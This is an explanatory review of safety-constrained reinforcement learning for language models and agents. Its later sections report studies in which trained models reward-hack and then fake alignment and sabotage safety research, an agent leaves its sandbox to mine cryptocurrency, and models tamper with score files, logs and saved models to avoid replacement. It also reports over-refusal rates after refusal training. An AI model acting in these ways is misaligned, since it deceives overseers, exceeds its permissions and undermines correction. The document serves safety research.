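If someone asks a chatbot how to become a serial killer, a complete, well-organised answer is more helpful than a refusal, but the refusal is safer. A person asked to pick the better answer must weigh helpfulness against safety, and people do this differently. Dai and colleagues therefore asked separately which answer was more helpful and which was safer.

Seventy annotators were hired from about 200 candidates. They first marked each answer as safe or unsafe, where "safe" meant posing no risk in any of 14 categories, such as violence, financial crime and privacy violations. They then compared pairs of answers to the same prompt, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. Each prompt had 3 to 6 answers, which make 3 to 15 pairs.

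Judging helpfulness and harmlessness separately takes at least twice as many judgements per pair as ordinary RLHF, but annotators agreed with one another more often. They agreed 69% of the time on helpfulness and 67% on harmlessness, compared with 62% when they gave a single overall preference.

The helpfulness comparisons train an ordinary reward model. The harmlessness comparisons and the safety labels train a cost model, which gives higher scores to more harmful answers, by minimising

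L(C) = − Σ log σ(C(worse) − C(better)) − Σ log σ(s · C(y))

Here σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)), and s is +1 if the annotator marked answer y as harmful and −1 if not. The first sum is the usual Bradley-Terry loss, which determines only differences between scores. A limit also needs a fixed zero point, which the second sum supplies. A cost of +2 corresponds to an 88% chance that an annotator would call the answer harmful, and a cost of −2 to a 12% chance.

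### A price on harm that adjusts itself

Ideally, no answer would ever have a positive cost. Reinforcement learning cannot easily guarantee this for every possible answer, so Dai and colleagues limited the average cost instead:

maximise E[R(x, y)] subject to E[C(x, y)] ≤ C_max

The Lagrangian method turns the limit into a price λ, called the multiplier. The policy learns to maximise

E[R(x, y)] − λ · (E[C(x, y)] − C_max)

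while a second rule keeps adjusting the price:

log λ(new) = log λ + α · λ · (average cost − C_max)

The weight on cost, λ, rises while the average cost is above the limit and falls once it is below. The table shows three updates with settings from the paper's last round of training: C_max = −3, α = 0.04 and a starting λ of 1. The average costs are invented, as are two answers to a prompt. The detailed answer has a reward of 6 and a cost of +1, and the cautious one has a reward of 2 and a cost of −2. Subtracting λ times the cost from each reward puts the detailed answer ahead by 4 − 3λ.

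| Update | Average cost | Distance from the limit | New λ | Lead of the detailed answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | 1.00 | +1.00 |
| 1 | +2 | 5 above | 1.22 | +0.34 |
| 2 | 0 | 3 above | 1.41 | −0.24 |
| 3 | −5 | 2 below | 1.26 | +0.21 |

After the second update, training favours the cautious answer. The average cost then drops below the limit, so the penalty weight falls and training favours the detailed answer again. The average cost of a policy trained this way can keep rising above the limit and falling back below it.

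### Three rounds of training

Dai and colleagues started with Alpaca-7B, a model with about 7 billion parameters, and trained it in three rounds. In each round, they collected labels on the latest model's answers and trained new reward and cost models before running reinforcement learning. From the second round on, they also attacked the model with prompts designed to provoke harmful answers and added the successful ones to the training prompts.

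The share of answers that annotators considered harmful fell from 53.1% to 2.5% on the evaluation prompts. Human evaluators rated the final model 364 Elo points higher than the original for helpfulness and 238 points higher for harmlessness. On the scale used in chess, a model with these leads would be expected to win about 89% of comparisons on helpfulness and 80% on harmlessness.

The researchers also tested seven fixed penalty weights for harm, from 0.01 to 100. Very low and very high weights improved either helpfulness or harmlessness at the expense of the other. Even the moderate weights of 1 and 2 did worse than the adjustable weight when GPT-4 judged the results. Conventional RLHF with a single overall preference made the model more helpful but improved harmlessness much less.

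### Limits on harm over many steps

*Safe RLHF* covered only single replies, whereas an agent can do harm at any step. A Markov decision process is a mathematical description of a task with several steps. It lists the possible situations and actions, the probability that an action leads from one situation to another, and the reward for each step. A constrained Markov decision process adds a cost for each step and a limit on the expected total:

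maximise E[Σ γᵗ · r(sₜ, aₜ)] subject to E[Σ γᵗ · c(sₜ, aₜ)] ≤ C_max

As before, γ discounts later steps. *Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Kline and Wei, 2026) presents two algorithms for this problem that learn directly from people's answers, without a reward or cost model. Like *Safe RLHF*, they are "primal-dual", meaning that they alternate between improving the policy and adjusting the weight on the safety constraint.

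Several people answer each question, and the algorithms invert the Bradley-Terry formula to calculate the difference in score from the share of votes. People also judge whether a single episode is harmless, and the share who say yes shows how far the episode is from the limit.

To find better actions, the first algorithm tries every action in every situation and has people compare the resulting episodes with ordinary ones. Liu and colleagues proved that its average shortfall in reward and its average violation of the limit are both at most of the order of

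1/√T + L · √(log M / M) + γᴴ/(1 − γ)

where T is the number of updates, M the number of people who answer each question, and H the length of an episode. L measures how much an error in the vote shares can distort the estimated scores. The first term is the error left because training stops after T updates. The second comes from asking a limited number of people, and the third from ignoring whatever happens after step H. Halving the first two terms takes four times as many updates and somewhat more than four times as many people per question, so the total number of judgements rises more than 16-fold.

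Each update also requires questions about every combination of situation and action. The artificial task used to test the algorithms had only 10 situations and 4 actions. With 64 people per question, even one pair of episodes per combination takes 40 × 2 × 64 = 5,120 comparisons for each update. Asking about every combination is infeasible for a language model, because every possible conversation so far counts as a situation.

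The second algorithm makes a small random change to the policy and has people compare episodes from before and after. It is a zeroth-order method, which means it estimates the direction of improvement from results without calculating derivatives. The method needs far fewer questions per update, but the first term of the bound becomes d/T^(1/4), where d is the number of combinations of situation and action. Halving that term takes 16 times as many updates.

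Simulated evaluators gave all the answers in the test. Going from 16 to 64 evaluators per question brought most of the benefit, and going to 256 added little.

Both guarantees are about averages over the whole of training. If half the versions of the policy exceed the limit by 0.1 and the other half stay 0.1 below it, the average violation is zero.

### Keeping every version within the limit

*Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) requires every version of the policy that runs during training to stay within safety limits. This includes the slightly altered versions that a zeroth-order method runs for comparison, which could be unsafe even when the current policy is safe.

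Instead of a price that reacts to violations, their algorithm uses a barrier that prevents them:

maximise V + η · Σ log mᵢ

V is the expected total reward, mᵢ is the margin by which the policy satisfies limit i, and η sets the strength of the barrier. The push away from a limit is proportional to η/mᵢ. If η is 0.1, this ratio is 0.1 at a margin of 1 and 10 at a margin of 0.01. The algorithm also keeps each step small enough that no margin shrinks by more than half, so a margin of 0.4 can fall to 0.2 and then to 0.1 but never reaches zero.

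The algorithm estimates the margins from people's judgements, so it subtracts an allowance for sampling error and treats the limit as closer than it probably is. Chen, Huang and colleagues proved that, with this allowance, there is a high probability that all versions produced during training stay within the limits.

The proof assumes a known starting policy, such as a model fine-tuned on good examples, that satisfies every limit with some margin. A developer has to verify this before training, which takes many judgements if the harm is rare. By the rule of three, showing that fewer than 0.1% of episodes are harmful takes about 3,000 episodes with no harm. The proof also assumes that whenever several margins become small, some change to the policy improves all of them.

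To get within roughly ε of the best safe policy, the algorithm needs a number of judgements of the order of

ε^(−8) + d⁵ · ε^(−7)

where d is now the number of weights being trained. With 8 weights and ε = 0.1, the second term is about 330 billion, leaving out constants and logarithmic factors. Doubling the number of weights multiplies it by 32.

In the language-model experiment, the researchers trained only eight parameters, in a small addition to a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model. The reward and cost models from *Safe RLHF* simulated the people. The table compares the results with those of Liu and colleagues' second algorithm.

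| | Barrier method | Primal-dual method |
|---|---|---|
| Versions over the limit | None | 43.5% |
| Worst margin | +0.025 | −0.51 |
| Final helpfulness, from 2.39 at the start | 2.74 | 2.94 |

The barrier method was safer during training but somewhat less helpful. Results were similar on an artificial task with three limits, where the barrier method never violated a limit, while about two thirds of the primal-dual method's versions did.

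The language-model run used about 157 million judgements, with 256 simulated people per question, 1,024 single answers and 512 pairs per update, and 300 updates. Real people would need about 1.3 million hours to make that many judgements at 30 seconds each.

### Rare disasters within an average limit

Even the barrier method limits only each version's average harm per episode, so a single episode can still do a lot of harm. Suppose a developer allows an average of one dollar of damage per episode. An agent that causes 500,000 dollars of damage once in 512,000 episodes stays within the limit, and a random review of 1% of the episodes would have a 99% chance of missing that episode.

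In *Safe RLHF*, very safe answers can also offset harmful ones in the average cost. If harmless answers have a cost of −3 and harmful ones +6, the average is zero when a third of all answers are harmful. The later rounds lower the limit on the average to −3, so fewer harmful answers can be offset this way.

*Physical AI* (2026) compares Lagrangian methods with constrained policy optimisation, which restricts how far each update can change the policy. In Safety Gym, a collection of simulated tasks, the Lagrangian methods stayed within the safety limit more consistently, but neither approach guarantees that any single episode is safe.

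Limiting the cost of every answer would be stricter than limiting the average, but *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) explains that this is hard to enforce with neural networks, because the cost of every possible response would have to stay below zero. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) argues that it would also make training brittle, because training would depend on the single worst violation. That paper limits the average instead, using a large fixed penalty that, unlike the fixed penalty weights Dai and colleagues tried, applies only while the average cost is too high.

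Tail-risk limits are a compromise. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) mentions conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average damage in the worst cases, such as the worst 1% of episodes. In the example with the 500,000-dollar disaster, the worst 1% is 5,120 episodes with an average damage of about 98 dollars, so a one-dollar limit on CVaR would rule this agent out. But if the disaster happens not to occur in the sample, the agent will look as safe by CVaR as it does by the average.

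A developer knows even the average only approximately. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) criticises *Safe RLHF* for giving no formal guarantee of how likely the trained model is to meet its limit, and proposes constraints that hold with high confidence.

### Errors in the measure of harm

A policy can over-optimise against a learned cost model just as it can against a reward model. If the cost model wrongly rates some harmful answers as safe, those answers satisfy the limit, and training favours any that also earn a high reward. The cost model in the first round of *Safe RLHF* correctly classified 96% of test answers as safe or harmful. In the next two rounds, after the researchers had added prompts from their attacks, the figure was about 85%.

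Fresh labels in each round correct some of these errors. A developer could also estimate costs pessimistically, as the barrier method does by allowing for sampling error. Another option is to train several cost models and use the highest estimate. DeepMind similarly trained an ensemble of reward models and measured uncertainty by how much they disagreed.

Neither kind of pessimism helps if people don't recognise the harm, as most testers didn't in Anthropic's experiment with dangerous commands. Asking more people would give a more precise estimate of their approval rate, but that rate would be no better as a measure of danger. Methods without a cost model avoid that model's errors but rely just as much on people's judgements.

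### Where the proofs may not apply

The proofs by Liu and colleagues assume that the policy has a separate setting for each action in each situation. A neural network uses the same weights in every situation, so making it more careful with email may also change how it handles files. Liu and colleagues leave large networks and tests on realistic language-model tasks for future work.

Chen, Huang and colleagues allow other kinds of policy, but their algorithm requires a value, set in advance, for how sharply the policy's behaviour can change when its weights change. This value is hard to establish for a large network. If it is set too low, a step can cross the limit, and if it is set too high, training becomes even slower. Both proofs also assume that a known formula links people's votes to the true scores.

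The barrier method's guaranteed margin also shrinks quickly as limits are added. Under the most favourable assumptions in the proof, it is about 0.08η with one limit and about 0.00001η with three. An agent with separate limits for privacy, spending and deleted files would need extremely precise estimates to use the guarantee.

### Constraints on agents that use tools

Many recent agents learn through group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a policy-gradient method whose baseline is the average reward of a group of attempts at the same task. GRPO divides the difference between each attempt's reward and this baseline by the spread of the group's rewards. *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Girgis and de Schaetzen, 2026) found that this division interferes with the Lagrangian method if the developer combines the reward and the costs into one number before dividing.

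Suppose a reward and two costs vary independently by the same amount and each has a weight of 1. After the division, each has an effective weight of 0.58. If the first cost violates its limit and its weight rises to 3, its effective weight becomes 0.90, but those of the reward and the second cost fall to 0.30. Enforcing one limit more strongly therefore weakens enforcement of the other. Normalising each signal separately before combining them avoids this. In tests on a gridworld, a driving benchmark and mathematics problems, the constrained method kept to its limits more consistently without losing performance.

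In *GPAgentBench-2K*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) applied constrained GRPO to an agent that plays a family doctor. The agent can question and examine a simulated patient, order tests, make a diagnosis, prescribe treatment or refer the patient to a specialist. The benchmark contains 2,428 cases based on real consultations. Its safety costs include failing to refer a patient who needs a specialist.

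Before any such training, Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest diagnostic accuracy of the 16 models tested, at 70.0%, but failed to refer 67.2% of the patients who needed a specialist. Kimi K2.6 missed only 40.3% of necessary referrals, but it also referred 71.8% of the patients it could have treated itself. Constrained training worked better than unconstrained training, but the researchers still considered the resulting safety far from clinically acceptable.

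*CAPO* (Dong, Pryzant and colleagues, 2026) leaves the agent's parameters unchanged and applies constraints through its instructions. A language model rewrites the instructions after reading what went wrong, using an adjustable weight on each limit to decide what to fix first. The limits cover behavior such as excessive tool use and unnecessary requests for help. On the customer-service test τ²-bench, variants of the method met all the limits in all six combinations of three domains and two models. Each method with fixed weights or no weights on the limits did so in at most one combination. Agents trained by GRPO with fixed penalties became more accurate in some settings but did not reliably stay within the limits.

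These limits, too, apply to averages over the test tasks. The researchers say that optimised instructions do not replace hard safeguards for irreversible or high-stakes actions.

Other projects reward safe behaviour without setting a limit on unsafe behaviour. In *Agent Safety Alignment via Reinforcement Learning*, Sha, Tian and colleagues (2025) train agents to carry out harmless requests, refuse malicious ones and ask the user to confirm sensitive ones. In *RUBAS*, Loye, Su and colleagues (2026) score whole episodes for helpfulness and for the safety of the tools, their inputs and the final response. Both papers report safer agents that remain useful, but a combined reward still allows an agent to trade safety for success.

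*Beyond Task Completion* (2026) notes that such work mostly concerns agents with structured tools, whose names and inputs show what an action does. Costs are harder to assign when an agent operates a computer by mouse, because the same click can open a folder or confirm its deletion.

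## Ordinary task training that makes agents less safe

Constrained training needs some measure of harm. Much agent training has none, because developers train the agent to finish harmless tasks. This training can still make the agent more likely to carry out harmful requests.

*Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning* (Hahm, Min and colleagues, 2025) measured this effect for supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate recorded examples of completed tasks. One set of examples showed how to operate websites, and another showed how to solve problems by writing and running code. The researchers fine-tuned three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on each set, and GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash on the code set only.

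They tested the web agents on 165 ordinary tasks, such as searching a forum or planning a route, and on 63 harmful ones, such as buying illegal goods or posting abuse on a mock website. The table shows the results before and after fine-tuning.

| Model | Ordinary tasks completed | Harmful tasks carried out | Harmful tasks refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 2.4% → 22.4% | 23.8% → 61.9% | 31.7% → 7.9% |
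| GLM-4-9B-Chat | 5.5% → 17.0% | 27.0% → 54.0% | 3.2% → 4.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 3.0% → 7.3% | 14.3% → 57.1% | 3.2% → 12.7% |

The paper's most prominent figures, a 20.0% gain in task success and a 38.09% rise in attack success, are percentage-point changes for Llama. In the code test, which included tasks such as deleting a critical system file, all five models carried out more harmful tasks and refused less often after fine-tuning. The share of harmful tasks they carried out rose by 9 to 28 points.

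Greater skill accounts for part of the rise in completed harmful tasks. An agent that becomes more capable therefore has to refuse more often to stay as safe as it was. Before fine-tuning, Qwen refused 2 of the 63 harmful web tasks and completed 9, so in 52 cases it neither refused nor succeeded. Afterwards it refused 8 but completed 36, because it had learned to operate websites. Llama's refusals fell from 20 to 5 while its completed harmful tasks rose from 15 to 39, so lost refusals can explain at most 15 of the 24 additional completions.

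The web agents were also instructed to try their best not to reject the user's demands. This may have kept refusals low throughout, but it can't explain the change, because the instructions were the same before and after training.

### An opening sentence that restores refusals

Before fine-tuning, every refusal Llama gave in the web test began with "I cannot". Fine-tuning made it much more likely to begin a response with words that start an action. When Hahm and colleagues forced the fine-tuned agent to begin each response with "I can't", it refused all the harmful web tasks, but its success on ordinary ones fell from 22.4% to 10.3%.

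Their remedy, Prefix Injection Guard (PING), searches for a better opening. GPT-4o writes five candidate prefixes, the agent starts its responses with each of them, and the search gives each prefix a score:

score = share of harmless tasks not refused + share of harmful tasks refused

A perfect prefix scores 2. GPT-4o takes the best prefixes so far and writes five more. For the web agents, the search ran for 20 rounds and tested each candidate on seven harmless and seven harmful tasks. Near-optimal prefixes usually appeared within three or four rounds. The best prefix for Llama was a reminder to help with constructive tasks and refuse harmful or unethical ones.

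On average, PING raised the refusal rate for harmful tasks by 68.3 percentage points on the web and 44.6 in code, while success on ordinary tasks fell by 1.8 points in both. This is a large effect for a method that changes no weights and needs 14 labelled tasks. The effect was much weaker for some code agents. Llama refused only 35.6% of harmful code tasks with PING, and adding a separate model to screen requests raised this to 39.1%.

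The position of the text also matters. Llama refused 79.4% of harmful web tasks with the prefix, but only 14.3% when the same search was used to find a similar sentence to put at the end of the user's request.

### Memory has a similar effect without training

An agent can also improve by keeping notes, as Mem0 and Cognee do with users' preferences. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests agents that write down lessons from their tasks. For each new task, the agent adds the three most relevant lessons to its prompt, without any change to the model's weights. In the main experiments, all the lessons came from harmless tasks.

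One version of the agent filled its memory in advance with lessons from 812 web tasks or 269 simulated household tasks, while the other kept adding lessons as it worked. The researchers tested seven models on 100 harmful browser tasks, 657 risky web situations and 269 hazardous household instructions. The table gives attack success rates for four of the models, before and after they received a pre-filled memory.

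| Model | Browser | Risky web situations | Household |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17% → 23% | 34.6% → 37.7% | 30.1% → 39.0% |
| GPT-4o | 37% → 50% | 56.9% → 63.6% | 21.2% → 29.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48% → 61% | 39.7% → 42.5% | 24.5% → 36.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 65% → 77% | 56.6% → 58.4% | 15.6% → 21.2% |

Claude's increase in the browser test is only six tasks and could be due to chance. But the rate rose for all seven models on all three tests, which is unlikely to happen by chance.

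Longer prompts can weaken a model's performance regardless of content, so Zhao and colleagues replaced the lessons with extra instructions of the same length. GPT-4o carried out 37 of the 100 harmful browser tasks originally, 38 with the extra instructions, and 51 with a memory that grew as it worked. The increase to 51 therefore came from the content of the lessons.

Annotators examined lessons that had turned a safe response into an unsafe one and found that most described how to complete tasks. In one household example, a lesson recommended activating key components, and the agent then planned to light a candle and put it in a cabinet. In up to 17% of the browser cases and 18 to 39% of the household cases, depending on the model, the agent had previously failed for lack of skill, and the lessons mainly helped it produce output in the right format.

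Retrieving more lessons at a time made the agents less safe. In a run of more than 800 tasks with Qwen3-32B, the attack success rate rose from about 52% to over 55% and never returned to its starting level.

Replacing fine-tuning with memory therefore does not avoid the problem, though it makes the damage easier to undo. A developer can read the lessons and delete the bad ones, or empty the memory to restore the original agent. However, each lesson may look harmless, so a reviewer who checks them one at a time could miss their combined effect. Notes about a user's taste in formatting may do less damage than lessons about completing tasks, but Zhao and colleagues did not test such notes.

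### Cheating that spreads to other behaviour

The training examples in Hahm's experiments showed agents doing what the task required. Reinforcement learning can also reward an agent for cheating, as it did with Composer's broken tool calls. In *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic trained models on coding environments where they could cheat. As Jose and Stastny (2026) recount in *Shallow Beliefs*, the models that learned to cheat also misbehaved elsewhere. For example, they pretended to share their developers' aims and sabotaged safety research. Researchers use the term emergent misalignment for cases like this, where narrow training produces bad behaviour in many unrelated situations.

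Jose and Stastny reproduced the effect with Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and 103 programming problems. They made the tests incorrect, so an honest solution would fail, and hinted in the instructions at ways to pass anyway. In the runs where the model learned to cheat, it was cheating in almost every attempt by the end of training, after only 24 updates. They then observed the model in simulated conversations and in two workplace scenarios where it could protect or benefit itself by harming people. They averaged ten measures of misbehaviour, and this score rose as the cheating began. It did not rise in models that never learned to cheat.

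They compared three ways of preventing the spread:

| Method | Does the model still cheat? | Misbehaviour elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Fix the flaws in the training environment | No | Low |
| State in the training instructions that cheating is acceptable | Yes | About as low as in models that never cheated |
| Train beforehand on documents that present cheating as acceptable | Yes | Higher than with no countermeasure |

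The second method, inoculation prompting, was also the most reliable of those that MacDiarmid and colleagues tried. A likely explanation is that the model has learned from ordinary text to associate cheating with bad intentions. Cheating no longer suggests bad intentions if the instructions permit it, so the model learns to cheat without also learning those intentions.

The third method failed. Jose and Stastny generated about 56,000 documents that described cheating as a useful way for developers to find flaws, and trained a model on them. The model then spoke favourably of cheating, even when challenged. Yet once it had learned to cheat, its misbehaviour scores were 0.37 to 0.55 across runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for cheating models that had not seen the documents. A developer who had relied on the model's answers would have expected lower scores. In another experiment, documents that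 linked cheating with particular ethical views led cheating models to adopt those views. The researchers conclude that such documents can create a new association more easily than they can override an old one.

The evidence for inoculation prompting is mixed. Jose and Stastny mention another replication, by Golechha and colleagues (2026), that found no measurable benefit. In Jose and Stastny's own setup, cheating was the only way to earn any reward, so their results don't show how much occasional cheating would produce the same spread.

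Inoculation also leaves the developer with an agent that cheats, so fixing the environments is preferable where possible. This can be a lot of work. *Avalon-M1* (2026) reports 305 fixes in 114 collections of environment code during one training run. Some environments revealed the names of hidden tests, and others contained the solution in their version history. The developers of *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) had a separate agent search for leaked solutions and other weaknesses, fixed what it found, and repeated this until it found no more. A more capable agent might still find an exploit that this one missed.

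### Why safety in chat does not guarantee safety with tools

Safety training on conversations does not always carry over to tool use. *AgentAlign* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) compared how models respond to harmful questions and harmful agent tasks. GPT-4o-mini and an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash refused around 90% or more of the questions but less than 20% of the tasks.

Zhang and colleagues attribute this to differences between the two kinds of request. A question about how to attack a website is a request for dangerous knowledge, whereas an agent task may involve searching for a script, downloading it and running it, all of which also occur in legitimate work. More conversational safety training may therefore improve a misbehaving agent's chat responses but barely change what it does with its tools.

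### Lost refusals, a habit of acting, or drift

Ordinary training may make agents less safe because new examples overwrite refusals. Llama's falling refusal rate supports this explanation, but the model could still recognise harm. Hahm and colleagues trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations, to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. In the fine-tuned agents, the probe's signal still indicated harm when averaged over the text of a harmful request, but not at the last token before the response. Adding the PING prefix made harm detectable at that token again.

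Pushing Llama's activations in the direction the probe had found raised the refusal rate for harmful tasks from 6% to 96%, but the agent then refused 98% of harmless tasks too. The direction may therefore represent refusal in general more than harm.

A habit of acting explains more of the results. Training examples and stored lessons from harmless tasks show the agent how to proceed but almost never when to stop. Such a habit would explain why memory makes an agent less safe even though no weights change, and why a few words at the start of a response can restore refusals. It doesn't explain the part of the increase in unsafe behavior that comes from greater skill.

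A third possibility is that the agent becomes less safe as training moves it away from the original model. If so, the drop in safety should depend on how far the model moves, and therefore on the training method.

### What on-policy training preserves

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, found that reinforcement learning makes a model forget less than supervised fine-tuning does. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, science questions or tool use, and a robot model on picking up objects. At the same level of skill on the new task, the models trained by reinforcement learning kept most of their earlier abilities, while the fine-tuned ones lost far more. The amount of forgetting closely followed

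E[KL(π₀ ‖ π)]

where π₀ is the original model, π is the trained one, and E is an average over the new tasks. In a small image-classification experiment, a quadratic curve in this quantity accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting. For the language models, it accounted for 71%. A developer can therefore estimate forgetting during training without testing every old ability.

The training method matters. Suppose, for example, that a model can solve a problem correctly by either method A or method B.

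| Model | Uses A | Uses B | Gets it wrong | KL(π₀ ‖ π) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 60% | 15% | 25% | 0 |
| After reinforcement learning | 79.2% | 19.8% | 1% | 0.60 |
| After fine-tuning on examples of B | 1% | 98% | 1% | 2.98 |

Both trained models are right 99% of the time. Reinforcement learning rewards correct answers from either method, so it makes the correct answers the model already gives more likely without changing their relative proportions. Fine-tuning on someone else's examples makes the model switch to method B.

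The reinforcement learning algorithm itself does not prevent forgetting. When Shenfeld and colleagues fine-tuned the image classifier on the correct labels closest to its original predictions, it forgot even less than it did with reinforcement learning. Fine-tuning on answers from a model trained by reinforcement learning worked as well as reinforcement learning.

None of this directly shows that models still refuse harmful requests after training. Shenfeld and colleagues tested abilities such as general knowledge, instruction following and coding, not refusals. *Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) provides more direct evidence because its measures of forgetting included two safety tests. The researchers trained Llama and Qwen models with up to 8 billion parameters on instruction following, general knowledge or arithmetic. Reinforcement learning caused no noticeable drop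 in the average score across the forgetting tests, mostly even without a KL penalty. Fine-tuning a model on answers it generated afresh before each pass through the data also substantially reduced forgetting. But an average can hide a fall in refusals, and the experiments did not cover agents that act over many steps.

Hahm's agents learned from recorded examples, so on-policy training might have preserved more of their refusals. But it would not have stopped them from using their new skills on harmful tasks they failed to refuse. A small average change on harmless tasks also doesn't guarantee a small change on harmful ones, which the agent never encounters during training. Jose and Stastny's models were trained on-policy, through reinforcement learning on their own attempts, and still became misaligned because the reward favoured cheating.

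### Adding refusals to the training data

If agents learn a habit of carrying out requests because their training examples never show a refusal, developers can add examples of refusing. Zhang and colleagues created a dataset for this from 240 short sequences of actions, such as searching the web and then sending a message. A language model wrote both harmful and harmless requests for each sequence, so that an agent could not tell them apart by the tools involved. Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote the refusals, and Mistral Large completed the harmless tasks in a simulated environment.

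The final dataset has 18,749 examples, including 4,010 from existing collections of harmless tool tasks. People did little beyond reviewing the action sequences and checking a sample of 100 requests. Three annotators checked the sample, and a majority of them accepted 93 requests. At that rate, about 1,000 of the 14,739 examples that didn't come from existing collections would be flawed.

The researchers fine-tuned three models with about 7 to 8 billion parameters each and tested them on AgentHarm, a benchmark of 176 harmful tasks and 176 harmless counterparts. The score on the harmless tasks includes credit for partly completed ones.

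| Model | Harmful tasks refused | Harmless tasks refused | Score on harmless tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-8B | 0% → 79.5% | 0% → 2.8% | 69.1% → 63.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 21.6% → 85.8% | 0% → 5.7% | 53.4% → 64.2% |
| Functionary-Small | 52.8% → 88.6% | 0.6% → 12.5% | 45.9% → 53.5% |

Instructing the untrained Ministral to refuse harmful requests raised its refusal rate from 0% to 0.6%. After training, the same instruction raised the rate from 79.5% to 88.6%, but the model also refused 18.2% of harmless tasks. With both training and the instruction, Qwen refused 97.2% of harmful tasks and 29.0% of harmless ones.

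When harmful requests are rare, even a low rate of mistaken refusals can produce more wrong refusals than correct ones. If 1 request in 1,000 is harmful, the trained Qwen model would correctly refuse about 86 out of every 100,000 requests and wrongly refuse about 5,700. The real number of mistakes would probably be lower, because AgentHarm's harmless tasks closely resemble the harmful ones and most everyday requests don't.

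The proportion of refusals in the data matters. When Zhang and colleagues removed their newly generated harmless examples, Qwen's score on harmless tasks fell from 64.2% to about 35%, and it refused more of them. When they removed the harmful requests, the model lost most of its safety gains. They chose the final mix using pilot experiments but did not report how few examples would have been enough, so fewer than 18,749 might also have worked.

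PING used 14 labelled tasks, which suggests that a model that already knows how to refuse may need very few. Zhao and colleagues found something similar when they added experience from 50 harmful tasks to agents' memories of harmless ones. Attack success kept rising when that experience contained only successful harmful actions. It rose much less when refusals were included, but the agents then completed fewer harmless tasks. An agent that learns from everything it does would also store the harmful requests it had wrongly carried out, so someone would have to filter those out first.

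AgentHarm consists of openly malicious requests, so it doesn't show whether training on refusals would stop an agent from deleting the wrong folder during a legitimate task. Zhang and colleagues also tested their models straight after training. An agent that keeps learning from users' corrections would see thousands more harmless tasks, and it might refuse harmful requests less often unless its developer kept adding new examples of refusals.

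## Harm done during training, and simulated environments as a remedy

The agents in those experiments became less safe during training, but the harm appeared only when researchers tested them afterwards. An agent can also do real damage while it is being trained.

*Let It Flow* (2025) describes such a case in the training of ROME, an open-source agent for programming and other computer work. Its developers trained it on more than a million episodes and ran tasks in sandboxes, isolated environments meant to contain any damage. The firewall of Alibaba Cloud, which hosted the training servers, reported a burst of security violations from them. The developers first suspected a configuration mistake or an outside attacker. When the violations kept recurring, they checked the training records and found that the alerts coincided with episodes in which the agent was calling tools and running code.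 The agent had taken unauthorised actions outside its sandbox, including mining cryptocurrency, that were neither requested in its tasks nor needed to complete them.

The developers note that they had seen no warning in the training curves. The policy gradient may explain why. Suppose an agent passes a task's tests 60% of the time, whether or not it also takes a harmful action. The baseline b is then 0.6, and R − b averages zero over the episodes that contain the harmful action. On average, training neither encourages nor discourages the action, though the action can still become more common by chance.

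The developers attribute the behaviour to reinforcement learning. Their account of the incident doesn't compare the agent with the model before this training, so it is unclear how much of the behaviour was new.

They then searched all their logs for similar problems and sorted them into three groups: harmful actions, breaches of the limits people had set, and behaviour that people couldn't trace or trust. They gathered scenarios of each kind and built a system that plants hazards in ordinary tasks. In a code-editing task, for example, changing a protected system file might look like a shortcut. They also produced examples of safe solutions for later training, but they don't report measuring how much these helped.

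### Tests for harm that the reward does not ask for

ROME's developers found the problem by accident. *The Missing Half* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports a systematic search for such behaviour. The harmful actions it studies differ from reward hacking because the reward doesn't call for them.

They distinguish ten types. A model might tamper with six kinds of files (recorded scores, training data, settings, program code, saved models or system logs), overload the computer's processors, storage or memory, or send private data to an outside server.

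The researchers trained models with 4 to 14 billion parameters to solve ordinary programming problems, using a program that ran and scored their code. They wrote 108 sets of standing instructions, 36 at each of three levels. The first level told the model to do something harmful, the second hinted at it, and the third gave only background information, such as that a file recorded the model's performance and that poor results could lead its developers to abandon it. In a further test, the researchers put the same instructions in a file that the model found while looking for its task. The table shows the share of training runs with harmful behaviour for four of the eight models.

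| Model | Told to do harm | Given a hint | Given background only | Background in a file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 100.0% | 85.6% | 74.4% | Not tested |
| Qwen3-14B | 91.7% | 49.4% | 25.6% | Not tested |
| Qwen3-4B with reasoning | 48.3% | 15.8% | 3.3% | 84.2% |
| Qwen3-8B with reasoning | 20.8% | 5.8% | 5.8% | 69.2% |

A run counted as risky if the model wrote harmful code even once, so the rate per output may be very low. If a run contained 5,000 outputs (an invented figure), one harmful output in about 3,700 would make 74% of runs risky. But a single harmful output can still destroy a developer's saved model.

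The two Qwen reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer, looked fairly safe when the background was in their instructions. They mostly worked on the programming problem and ignored the rest. When run as agents, they had to read files to find the problem, and they acted on what they read. The file's name presented it as an important message, which may have led them to give it more weight.

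The background texts supplied different motives, such as avoiding replacement, winning a conflict with someone else's goals, or protecting an intern's career. Average rates for all of them were between 38% and 45%, so removing one kind of motive from the training environment would not solve the problem.

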